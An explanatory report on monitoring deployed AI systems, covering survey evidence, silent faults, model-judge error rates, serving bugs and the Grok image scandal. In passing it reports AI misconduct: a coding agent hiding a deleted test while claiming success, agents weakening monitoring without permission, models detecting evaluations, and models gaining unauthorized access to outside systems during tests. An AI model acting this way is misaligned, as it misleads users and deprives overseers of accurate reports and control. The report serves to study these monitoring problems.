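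These surveys collect people's reports of AI use and results, and analysts then estimate how the two vary together. The surveys do not assign teams to use or avoid AI. A team with a tight deadline might both adopt AI heavily and release carelessly, and the data would show a link even if the AI did no harm. Analysts can adjust only for differences they have measured. Respondents may also misjudge their own teams. More than 80% of those in 2025 believed that AI had made them more productive, but this is weaker evidence about their output than about their opinions.

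DORA gives its 2025 estimates with 89% credible intervals, meaning that, under its model, there is an 89% probability that the true value lies within each range. The intervals cover the uncertainty from surveying a limited number of people, but not the possibility that the model left something out. The effects are also modest, on a chart that runs from −0.05 to 0.20 standardized units. An effect of 0.1 in these units usually means that a team one standard deviation above average in AI use would score a tenth of a standard deviation higher on the outcome. This could matter across an industry, but would be hard to notice in any one team.

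The rise in instability is the firmer result because it appeared in both years. The throughput result reversed within a year, perhaps because the tools improved, people learned to use them, or the respondents were different.

Kim concludes that faster coding requires faster feedback. He cites a trial at Adidas in which teams with quick feedback and loosely connected software became 20% to 30% more productive, while teams tied to the company's central planning system gained little or nothing. He also says that a control system must run at least twice as fast as whatever it controls, and attributes this rule to the Nyquist stability criterion. The factor of two comes from the sampling theorem, a separate result about how often one must measure a signal to reconstruct it. As an analogy, the rule still shows the difficulty, since a team that releases twice a day but takes 14 days to notice a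 fault falls far short of it.

Figures from 2026 need more careful reading. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about a DORA report on return on investment, links AI adoption to a 242% rise in incidents per pull request (a proposed set of code changes) and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. It also describes a model in which the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%.

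The last two figures are compatible, because a failure rate one-fifth higher on one-third more changes gives 60% more failures. The first figure, a 242% rise in incidents per pull request, does not fit with them. If total incidents rose by only 60%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by about half (1.6 / 3.42 = 0.47), but the post describes teams doing more work. The 242% may therefore come from different teams or a different way of averaging, and it is a poor basis for estimating the harm from releasing quickly.

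### Failures that teams do not count

DORA measures instability in two ways. The change fail rate is the share of releases that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix. The rework rate is the share of releases that are unplanned responses to an incident. Both depend on somebody noticing a problem.

That is a reasonable basis for counting crashes, but it misses many failures of AI behavior. Suppose a team makes 100 releases, of which five crash the service and five make its answers subtly worse. If the team notices one of the subtle faults soon enough to intervene, its change fail rate is 6%, although 10% of its releases were bad. If better monitoring then lets it notice four of them in time, the rate rises to 9%, and the team looks less stable by this measure even though it is better off.

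Claude Code's lower reasoning setting stayed in place for 34 days, so it hardly counts as a release that needed immediate intervention. The reversal might count as rework, but only if Anthropic treated the complaints as an incident. A team might not record an edited prompt or a changed setting as a release. DORA's third relevant measure, the time to recover from a failed release, has a similar weakness. A team that measures from when it discovers a fault will report a quick recovery even if the fault had been live for a month.

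Faults can stay hidden in ordinary software in the same way. On 12 November 2026, most users of Microsoft's Exchange Online lost access to their email, in an outage that lasted nearly 24 hours. Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage partly to a fix for the servers that direct network traffic, which Microsoft began releasing in July. The fix reached servers worldwide over several weeks and ran for more than three months without trouble. Load tests had missed a defect in the fix because they tended to use machines with fewer processor cores, on which the defect was less severe. The defect was triggered only under an unusual load, with nearly 14% of server capacity out of service.

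By DORA's definition, the July release would have counted as a success until November. Microsoft discovered the problem because servers stopped responding. If the same fix had instead made one answer in 50 slightly worse, Microsoft might never have noticed.

DORA's results therefore apply only partly to AI services. Larger changes are harder to review whether they affect a payment page or a chatbot, so the explanation about batch size probably applies to both. The estimates do not transfer, because the surveys covered software delivery and did not measure the quality of a model's answers. The surveys also do not show whether faster release produces more silent faults or only leaves less time to find them.

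### Pressures that favor release over monitoring

Fast feedback may be what makes rapid release safe, but many developers do not invest in it first. Rao and colleagues gathered explanations for this at NIST's workshops in April and May 2025. The first two brought together outside specialists and federal agencies, and a larger one followed with members of the NIST AI Consortium. Staff took near-verbatim notes, and two reviewers sorted the anonymous quotations by theme. Rao and colleagues also reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and adding others from citations and attendees' suggestions.

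This method can show that practitioners face a problem, but not how many face it or how much damage it causes. People who attend a workshop on monitoring probably worry about it more than most practitioners do. The workshops also took place before the AI releases and outages of 2026, so their findings reflect the pressures of an earlier, slower period.

Competition was one of those pressures. An attendee described a mindset of "move fast and break things" even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Another pointed out that monitoring is an extra feature that nobody will pay for unless customers want it. A third complained that developers face few requirements to consider the people their systems might harm. Part of the problem is that developers lose customers when they delay a release, while users bear much of the harm from a faulty one. Good monitoring is also hard to advertise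 because customers never see the problems it prevents.

Monitoring also takes a lot of work, particularly when people have to read the answers. If a reviewer needs three minutes to grade a conversation, they can grade 160 in an eight-hour day. Grading the 2,800 answers needed to detect a 3-point drop from an 80% pass rate would take one reviewer 17.5 working days. A team that releases twice a day would need 35 full-time reviewers to check every release this way, before allowing for weekends or disagreements between reviewers. Rao and colleagues quote the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's warning that people may not be able to keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring. Attendees asked how to combine human grading with model judges, which are faster but make their own errors.

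Baker and colleagues, in a paper that the NIST review cites, expect that developers may have to deploy slightly weaker models or spend more on computing to keep an agent's reasoning open to inspection. They call this a "monitorability tax". A company that accepts this tax while its competitors do not will have a slower or less capable product.

Slow procedures can also obstruct monitoring. One attendee said an organization could take months to approve even a study exempt from the full rules for research on people. By then the team may have replaced the system it wanted to study. Extra approval steps do not necessarily make an organization more careful if they delay the people checking what its product is doing.

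Responsibility is also often divided, and Rao and colleagues list who should monitor as an open question. In the boot shop's case, the supplier knows it changed the model but doesn't know the shop's return rules, and the shop may not know that the model changed. Each could reasonably expect the other to notice a wrong answer about refunds. Bommasani and colleagues, also cited in the review, found that developers do not know how customers use their models unless those customers monitor the use and share what they learn. Attendees said that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and some have reasons to keep them private.

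The same competition can leave less time for testing before release. When OpenAI described its six months of work on GPT‑4, it said that future systems might sometimes need longer, and that governments and developers would have to ensure that "no one cuts corners to get ahead". OpenAI released five major updates to GPT‑4o in about a year, on average little more than ten weeks apart. An update to an existing model may need less testing than a new one, and automated evaluations can finish in hours. But some problems build up slowly during ordinary use, and these will remain hard to find on any short schedule.

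### Outages linked to AI-assisted changes

In 2026, several reports suggested that AI tools had made releases riskier at large companies. The best-known dispute concerned Amazon, whose retail site had four severe incidents in one week in March. During one of them, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The reference was removed before the meeting the document was written for. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's internal note also described the incidents as having a "high blast radius", meaning each affected a large part of the system.

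Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused any of the outages discussed at the meeting. It said that only one involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In Amazon's view, the underlying problem was that its systems had let a user's error spread too far.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the internal document covered several months and Amazon's denial covered about a week. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code, for example when an engineer types a command that a chatbot suggested. Amazon also denied adding new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, but Roytburg cites documents obtained by CNBC in which a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction"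 in releases to critical parts of the store. Without the full incident records, outsiders cannot tell how many of the earlier failures AI contributed to.

An earlier disagreement was also about what to blame. The Financial Times had reported that Amazon's AI coding tools caused at least two outages at its cloud division. According to GeekWire, Amazon acknowledged a limited disruption to one service in one region in December 2025, but attributed it to a user who had misconfigured access controls. Both accounts could be accurate if a person gave a tool too much access and the tool then did something harmful. In that case, an incident count that allows only one cause per incident would omit either the tool's action or the permission that allowed it.

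A survey by Undo, which sells debugging software, produced a much larger figure. Of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, critical software, 81% said their organization had experienced an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). The leaders, surveyed in July and August 2026, also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their engineers fully understood it.

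The 81% is hard to interpret without a comparison. Large companies have incidents regularly, and if AI helps to write most of their code, most incidents will have some link to AI even if the code is no worse than before. The survey also counts companies with at least one incident, so a company with one brief failure has the same weight as a company with 50. Undo also stands to benefit from the finding. The survey's result on speed is more surprising, since 79% of respondents said that their release cycles were no faster than before AI, while a year earlier DORA had found that throughput rose with AI use. Engineers reportedly spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code, which may explain how a team can write code faster without releasing it sooner.

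A series of outages in November 2026 prompted similar suspicions. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, counts seven organizations with major failures in five days and reports Microsoft's statement that AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. He accepts this, but argues that if people could not foresee such failures in software they had written and reviewed themselves, they will do worse with code they have barely read. His warning is plausible, but Microsoft's outage is not evidence that AI-written code has already caused such failures.

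AI does seem to have contributed to some of the other November outages by finding security flaws faster than companies could safely repair them. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner said that badly implemented patches were linked to an outage of an internal communications system at the National Security Agency and to failures at several banks. The month before, Bank of America disclosed that it had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

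In this case, waiting carries a risk that better testing cannot remove. Attackers can exploit a known flaw until the patch is in place, and they have AI tools too. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully. He expects the surge to peak and then subside as companies repair the underlying problems, and compares the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is better than letting it collapse. The comparison leaves out the risk that a faulty patch can fail long after systems are back in normal use, as Microsoft's July fix did.

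## What monitoring can see in a running AI system, and what it misses

A chatbot that starts quoting last year's returns page doesn't cause an outage the way Microsoft's faulty fix did, so its developers have to find the fault through weaker signals. The table lists what seven kinds of signal would show if the boot shop's chatbot had this fault. The delays are rough estimates.

| Signal | Usual delay | What it shows when the chatbot quotes the old page |
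|---|---|---|
| Service metrics | Seconds to minutes | Normal speed and no errors |
| Traces | Seconds to minutes | Which page the search returned, if the shop records it |
| Drift tests | Hours to days | No change, because customers ask the same questions as before |
| Repeated evaluations | Minutes to a day | Wrong answers about returns, if someone has updated the test set |
| Model judge | Minutes to hours | A good answer if the judge checks it against the old page, a bad one if it has the current rules |
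| Ratings and complaints | Minutes to weeks | Little, until the shop refuses a refund the chatbot promised |
| Real outcomes | Days to months | Staff overruling the chatbot when parcels arrive |

### Service metrics and traces

Service metrics, which arrive first, reveal crashes, overload and slow responses, and occasionally a quality fault. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a study based on focus groups with people who run such systems, describes a case at an e-commerce company in which someone noticed that a model was handling far fewer requests than usual. They traced the drop to an input that another system had stopped sending. If the software had filled the gap with a default value, the number of requests might have stayed normal while the model's predictions got worse.

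A team can add metrics that are closer to quality, such as answer length or the share of customers who ask for a human, but these are only proxies. Shorter answers may be clearer, or they may leave out the exchange, so the team has to grade answers from before and after the change to find out which. Naveed and colleagues list validating proxies among six directions for future work.

Traces hold far more detail, so a busy service rarely keeps all of them. If it keeps a random 1% of 10 million requests a day, a fault in 1 of 1,000 requests will appear in about 100 of the stored traces. But when a customer complains, there is only a 1% chance that the trace of that conversation was kept. Some teams therefore wait until a request has finished, then keep every trace that contains an error or took unusually long. This works well for crashes, but it doesn't select the trace of a wrongly promised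 refund, which contains no error and looks normal.

An agent's trace can show whether each tool call had valid arguments and whether the agent finished all or only part of the task. Recording this is harder when several agents work on different machines. Communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of all the agents at the same instant, according to a paper by Biswas that Rao and colleagues cite.

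A list of actions also leaves out the agent's reasons, so engineers read the reasoning text that many models write as they work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organization Transluce, describes a coding agent that said it had converted a project's tests when it had deleted one it failed to convert. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning just before the announcement, but not in the final message. Visible reasoning is becoming a weaker signal of what the most advanced models are doing, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute.

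### Drift tests

A drift test compares recent data with data from a reference period, usually one in which the system worked well. Suppose 60% of the shop's questions used to be about returns, 30% about delivery and 10% about sizes, and this week the shares are 45%, 45% and 10%. One common measure of the difference is the population stability index:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - r_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{r_i}$$

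Here *r* is a topic's share in the reference period and *a* is its share now. Returns contribute 0.043, delivery contributes 0.061 and sizes contribute 0, so the index is 0.104. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action and a value above 0.25 indicates a large shift.

The index measures how much the questions have changed, not whether the chatbot's answers are right. A postal strike could cause this shift while the chatbot still answers well. If the shop cuts its refund period on full-price boots from 60 days to 45 and forgets to update the returns page, customers will ask the same questions as before and the index will stay near zero, but many of the answers will be wrong. Statisticians call this change in the relationship between questions and their correct answers concept drift, and a test based only on the questions cannot detect it.

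Heavy traffic makes false alarms more likely if the team relies on statistical significance. With a million requests in each batch, a rise in one topic's share from 30.0% to 30.2% is significant at the 5% level, although nobody would need to act on it. The team can instead set a minimum size of change that triggers an alert, but then it has to decide what size matters.

In five of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues ran, participants could easily detect shifts but struggled to tell technical failures from harmless changes. One participant said the metrics "naturally go up or down". That participant's team, at a financial technology company, reduced false alarms by acting only when several signals moved together, such as a rise in missing values for one input and a change in the model's predictions.

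The same team also compared customer groups. During one incident, predictions shifted in every group, with more false positives in some and more false negatives in others. A holiday or sales campaign tends to affect only some customers, so a change this broad suggested an internal fault. The cause was an outage in a system that the model depended on.

Automatically retraining a model whenever its data drifts can make it perform worse. One team reported that short-lived events had entered its training data. The retrained model adapted to the temporary pattern, then performed worse once the pattern disappeared.

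### Repeated evaluations

A team can send its own fixed set of questions to the live service, perhaps every hour, so that changes in how customers use the service don't affect the score. If the score falls, the cause must be the service, the test itself or chance. The questions also pass through the live routing, settings and chips, which a test on a separate machine would bypass.

The questions go out of date, however. If the refund period changes, a test set written earlier will mark the correct new answer as wrong and the old one as right. Fixed questions also cover only problems someone anticipated, so some developers replay real conversations before a release. Rao and colleagues note that models have sometimes detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

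### What a model judge's flags mean

A team can look for problems that its test questions don't cover by sampling real conversations and having a model judge grade them against a rubric, or written grading instructions. The judge can grade thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few. But serious faults are usually rare, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false flags than correct ones.

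Suppose a judge grades 100,000 answers, of which 1 in 1,000 is faulty. The judge's sensitivity, the share of faulty answers it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of sound answers it passes, is 99%. It will flag 90 of the 100 faulty answers and 999 of the 99,900 sound ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right, or about 8%. In general:

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{S_e\,\pi}{S_e\,\pi + (1 - S_p)(1 - \pi)}$$

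Here *π* is the true fault rate, *S*ₑ is the sensitivity and *S*ₚ is the specificity. Raising the sensitivity barely helps, because even if the judge caught all 100 faults, only 9% of its flags would be correct. Raising the specificity to 99.9% instead would make 47% of its flags correct.

A second judge can review the first judge's flags. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, 81 true flags and 10 false ones remain, so 89% are right, but missed faults rise from 10 to 19. Two copies of the same model will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second will remove fewer false alarms than in this calculation.

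False alarms also distort the estimated fault rate. A team that took the flags at face value would put the rate at 1.1%, eleven times too high. If it knows the judge's error rates, it can work backward from the share of answers flagged, *f*:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{f + S_p - 1}{S_e + S_p - 1}$$

The numerator subtracts the expected false alarms, and the denominator allows for the faults the judge misses. With *f* at 1.089%, the formula gives the correct rate of 0.1%. But a small error in the assumed specificity can distort the estimate. If the specificity is really 98.9% and the team assumes 99%, the estimate more than doubles, to 0.21%.

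Having people check some of the judge's work is safer. If reviewers read a random 300 of the 1,089 flagged answers and confirm faults in 25 (8.3%), the estimate for all the flagged answers is about 91 faults, with a 95% range of roughly 60 to 130. At three minutes per answer, the reading takes 15 hours.

This still leaves out the faults the judge passed. Reviewers could read 1,000 of the 98,911 unflagged answers, but if only about 10 of the 98,911 are faulty, they would probably find none. By the rule of three, finding none would still be consistent with nearly 300 missed faults. The team learns more by giving the judge 200 answers already known to be faulty. If it flags 180, its sensitivity is about 90%, and dividing 91 by 0.9 gives about 101 faults in total, or about 1 in 1,000 answers.

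The result depends on whether those 200 answers resemble the faults now occurring. The team has no set of examples for a new kind of fault.

Errors by the judge also make changes harder to detect. If the true fault rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the share of answers flagged rises only from 1.09% to 1.18%. The sample-size formula for comparing two versions shows that detecting this rise takes more than 200,000 graded answers per version, compared with about 16,000 with a perfect judge. The judge may also change if its supplier updates the model behind it. A team can check for this by having the judge regrade the same old answers at regular intervals.

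Zhang used model judges to review 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. One judge looked for agents that exaggerated their success, and the other for agents that weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. In a public dataset, the judges found severe exaggeration in 1.8% of sessions and severe weakening of monitoring or review in 1.9%. If the second judge wrongly marked even 1% of sound sessions as severe, about half of the cases it found would be false alarms.

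Zhang's other data make an error rate that high unlikely. The judge found severe weakening of monitoring in 0.0% of 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions, whereas a 1% false-alarm rate would have produced about 37 cases. The judge may still have made more mistakes on the public sessions, which came from other users and projects.

The rarer a behavior is, the lower a monitor's false-positive rate must be to keep false alarms from outnumbering real cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All the known cases happened during cybersecurity tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed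 those and found the four incidents the company already knew about, with no others as serious. If that review had wrongly flagged 1% of harmless transcripts, it would have raised about 92,000 false alarms.

An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four incidents. The search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The fourth incident was in that set, so even a very sensitive judge could not have flagged it.

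### User reports and real outcomes

Users notice faults that no rubric covers, but only some users report them. An attendee at NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or only unhappy users to answer them. Rao and colleagues also cite Dai and colleagues, who point out that people won't report a problem if it takes too much effort or they don't know they can. The number of complaints therefore depends on the reporting system as well as the faults. If the shop's error rate doubles in the same week that a redesign makes users half as likely to use the complaint button, the number of complaints will stay level.

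Ratings also reflect how an answer seems when the user reads it. If a shop's chatbot wrongly promises a customer a refund, the customer will probably be pleased with the answer. When the shop refuses to pay two weeks later, the customer may complain to the returns desk, where nobody connects the complaint to the chatbot.

Some of the most useful reports of problems come from inside the company. In five of the seven focus groups run by Leest et al., teams relied on colleagues or business partners to notice odd results. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." These people often know what a correct result looks like, but nobody has written that knowledge down in a form that software could use to check results.

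Real outcomes come closest to ground truth, but they are usually the last signal to arrive. A lender may need years to learn whether borrowers repay. Dolin and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, describe correct answers in live use as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". If an outcome takes 30 days to appear, a team that depends on it needs at least 30 days to detect a problem.

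Acting on a prediction can prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose a model predicts that a patient is likely to return to hospital, doctors intervene early, and the patient stays well. Nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the treatment worked. Two of the teams in the focus groups made predictions for a small control group and did not act on them. Two others said that regulation or business risk ruled this out. In the hospital case, it would mean withholding care from people predicted to be at risk.

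Even outcomes that arrive promptly can be hard to interpret. Sales may rise after a new recommendation model goes live because the model is better, or because a competitor has run out of stock. One participant said it was hard to attribute business results to a change of model because those results appeared only at the end of a long chain. A controlled experiment can separate the two causes, but teams often postponed running one because experiments were expensive and the effects were small.

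### The Claude serving bugs of August and September 2025

In August 2025, three faults in the software that serves Claude began to overlap, and Anthropic's tests missed all of them. The dates below come from Anthropic's account.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests routed to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix released on 4 September; in place on Anthropic's own platforms and Google's by 16 September |
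| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August; Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Wrong choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens. Users began reporting worse answers early in August, but staff could not tell these reports apart from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to the long-input servers, and complaints spiked the same day. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

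The routing was "sticky", so once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. If Anthropic had routed each message independently, a user who sent 20 messages would have had a 15% chance of reaching the wrong server at least once, usually for a single answer. Sticky routing meant that fewer conversations were affected, but each of those could go wrong repeatedly. Some users therefore had a bad experience for hours, while others using the same model that day noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

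Reports also varied by platform. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's equivalent. The other two faults affected neither platform, so a company that used Claude through Google would have had little reason to believe the complaints.

The fault in choosing tokens came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, engineers had found that the most probable token was sometimes dropped from consideration, and had added a workaround. In August, they rewrote the code to fix what they believed was the underlying cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. Whether that bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

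Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding test that runs only the finished program will pass a model that makes a syntax error and then corrects it. The user still has to wait for the correction and may lose confidence in the tool. The evaluations were also noisy, so small drops in scores were easy to mistake for chance.

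The company does not separately explain why its canary groups failed to reveal the faults. A canary group can reveal only what the team measures on it. If the team measured only speed, error rates and the same noisy evaluations, the results would probably have looked normal. The load-balancing change added another difficulty because it did harm only in combination with a routing fault that was already live.

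Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production servers. Because sticky routing keeps each conversation on the same servers, a test that sends 300 questions in a single conversation has a 99.2% chance of missing a fault that sends 0.8% of conversations to the wrong servers. A test that sends each question in a new conversation has a 91% chance of reaching the wrong servers at least once. Even then, only two or three of the 300 answers would come from those servers, so the team would need to know which server produced each answer.

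User reports led engineers to at least one affected model. After rolling back the token change for Haiku 3.5, they noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug and rolled back the change there too. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change from that model as a precaution. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software.

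### Logs that engineers cannot read

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation. They limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not freely examine the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

Other organizations face similar limits. Pratt and Tanjaya, cited by Rao and colleagues, note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that a supplier may have promised its business customers not to share their information at all. Chan and colleagues, also cited by Rao and colleagues, warn that even after names are removed, timestamps and details of what an agent did could help an outsider identify its user.

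One response is to give staff summaries of many conversations instead of the conversations themselves. The boot shop could have a model write a one-line description of each conversation, leaving out names, addresses and order numbers. Software would then group similar descriptions and discard any group with fewer than, say, 50 conversations, because a small group might identify someone. Staff would see only the name and size of each remaining group, such as 640 conversations under "asks to return sale boots after the deadline".

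Anthropic's Clio provides aggregated information of this type. Tamkin and colleagues, who developed it, describe a trade-off between privacy and the level of detail it can reveal. In the boot shop, if 20 customers wrote in Welsh and all received the wrong deadline, their group would be too small to appear. Lowering the minimum group size to 10 would reveal the group, but would also make it easier to identify the customers.

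Grouping can show what people ask about without showing whether the answers were right. In the example, anywhere from none to all of the 640 customers might have received correct advice. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio cannot definitively determine what users intend, and that patterns found with it may not apply to other AI systems.

A team can use aggregated data to decide where to look, then ask the affected users for permission to read their conversations. A report button that grants this permission is also useful, although the conversations it collects come only from people who chose to complain.

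### Partial views

An organization with full access to its own logs may still lack information it needs. Srikumar and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, write that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information about a deployed system. An employer may also not know which systems to monitor, because some staff use AI services through personal accounts or on their own devices.

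If the boot shop's error rate rises, the shop can read the conversations but can't see whether its supplier has just changed a server. The supplier has a record of the change but may be contractually barred from reading the conversations. Each could run its own test, but they would find the cause sooner if the supplier gave every response an identifier for the configuration that produced it. The shop could then report which configurations were giving wrong answers without sharing any customer's words.

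Similar gaps exist inside companies. In the focus groups, data engineers usually monitored the source data, while machine-learning teams monitored the model's predictions. Faults often crossed from one team's area to the other's. One team told Leest and colleagues that it had spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in how source data entered the system. Another discovered only after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data.

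The records needed to trace a fault often existed. One participant said their team tracked configuration versions but did not automatically match version changes to sudden changes in the data. A match would give engineers a place to start investigating a fault, though it would not prove the cause. Two of the seven groups had automatically generated maps of how data moved through their systems. One used its map to quickly find the step that had reduced the number of samples.

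Published monitoring methods have the same gaps. Naveed and colleagues divide a machine-learning system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent's planning and tools, the servers, and the application with its business results. None of the 94 sources they reviewed covers all five, and only eight cover four. Software now does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still do much of the work of choosing what to measure and finding out what went wrong.

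### How thin the evidence is

Many companies sell monitoring tools, but few have published tests of how well the tools work. Naveed and colleagues' review includes 78 sources that present an approach or tool, and 45 of them offer no formal evaluation. Another 24 report offline or controlled evaluations, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. Of the 45 without an evaluation, 42 are outside the academic literature, mostly websites of companies that sell the tools.

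These pages often give numbers that do not measure how many faults the tools missed or how many false alarms they raised. One supplier reports that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another that it has monitored over 10 billion model outputs. Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, reports that more than 600 Anthropic engineers use its product and that they resolve incidents 20% to 30% faster.

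The gap between claims and evidence is widest for generative AI, where most claims in the sources are untested. Most of the existing tests measure technical performance, such as accuracy or speed, and few measure whether monitoring helped its users or improved business results. A monitor could detect 95% of planted faults in a test and still make no difference in practice if engineers have learned to ignore its alerts.

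Evidence about what teams actually do is also limited. Leest and colleagues spoke to 37 people from six organizations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce, in sessions of about an hour. They asked participants to walk through real incidents, which probably produced more reliable answers than asking for general opinions, but they did not examine the teams' dashboards, alert settings or incident tickets. The discussions were mainly about models that make predictions, such as whether a transaction is fraudulent, so the findings may not all apply to chatbots and agents.

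None of the participants had deployed the more elaborate methods researchers have proposed, such as causal diagrams for tracing a data shift to its source. Many teams lack much simpler tools. In a survey cited by Leest and colleagues, 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or only custom-built ones.

Outsiders can seldom inspect a leading AI developer's evidence about its own models, including its monitoring records. A partial exception is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It covers the August 2026 report's section on misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, in high-stakes settings.

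Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and did not independently test the company's monitoring. They took on the work before Anthropic published an update on independent evaluators, and they did not have the level of access described in that update. They expect different terms for future reviews. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. According to METR, the company redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusions.

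## Harms that build up before anyone notices

Harm from an AI system can build up because huge numbers of people run into a fault within days, or because one person relies on the system for months. It can also grow because nobody compares the system's output with what later happened, or because the people affected don't use the system and have no way to report the harm.

Some developers know about the risk of these harms and release a system anyway, or see the damage and are slow to stop it. Better monitoring helps if a developer would act on what it learned, but changes little if the developer already knows. The remedy then is a limit on the release itself or someone with the power to stop it.

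### Grok's image editing on X

On 29 December 2025, the social network X gave users a tool for altering photographs with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users asked Grok to put real people in bikinis or sexual poses, and it posted the results publicly. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported complaints on 3 January and a post on Grok's account admitting "lapses in safeguards". The account publishes generated text, so the post may not have been a company statement. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, which Newswav republished, X restricted the tool to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January.

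Three organizations estimated the scale from samples of Grok's images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, counted all sexualized images, while The New York Times (2026) counted those of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) counted images of people in minimal attire.

| Organization | Images examined | What it counted | Share of images |
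|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Random 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of adults or children | 65% |
| The New York Times | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualized images of women | 41% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, in a report of 5 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The shares differ at least partly because they are defined differently. In AI Forensics' sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire presented as women, which works out to about 43% of all images, close to the newspaper's 41%. Minimal attire is not always sexualized, so the similarity may be partly coincidence.

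CCDH classified 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images as sexualized. It then applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok made in those 11 days, for a total of about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Random sampling error would move that total by only about 30,000 either way. Classification errors could matter much more, because CCDH used AI to help sort the images and people disagree about when a swimsuit picture is sexualized. The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* describes a similar method, in which two AI models sorted the images and people checked a selection.

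The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images. Scaling up from them gives a total of about 23,000, or one every 41 seconds, with a 95% sampling range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. AI Forensics found that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure includes images that were not sexualized.

X could have discovered the problem without better monitoring, because the images were public and about 65% of them were sexualized. Complaints reached the press within five days. If Grok produced images at a steady rate, it made about 1.6 million of the 3 million sexualized images after those complaints, from 3 January onward.

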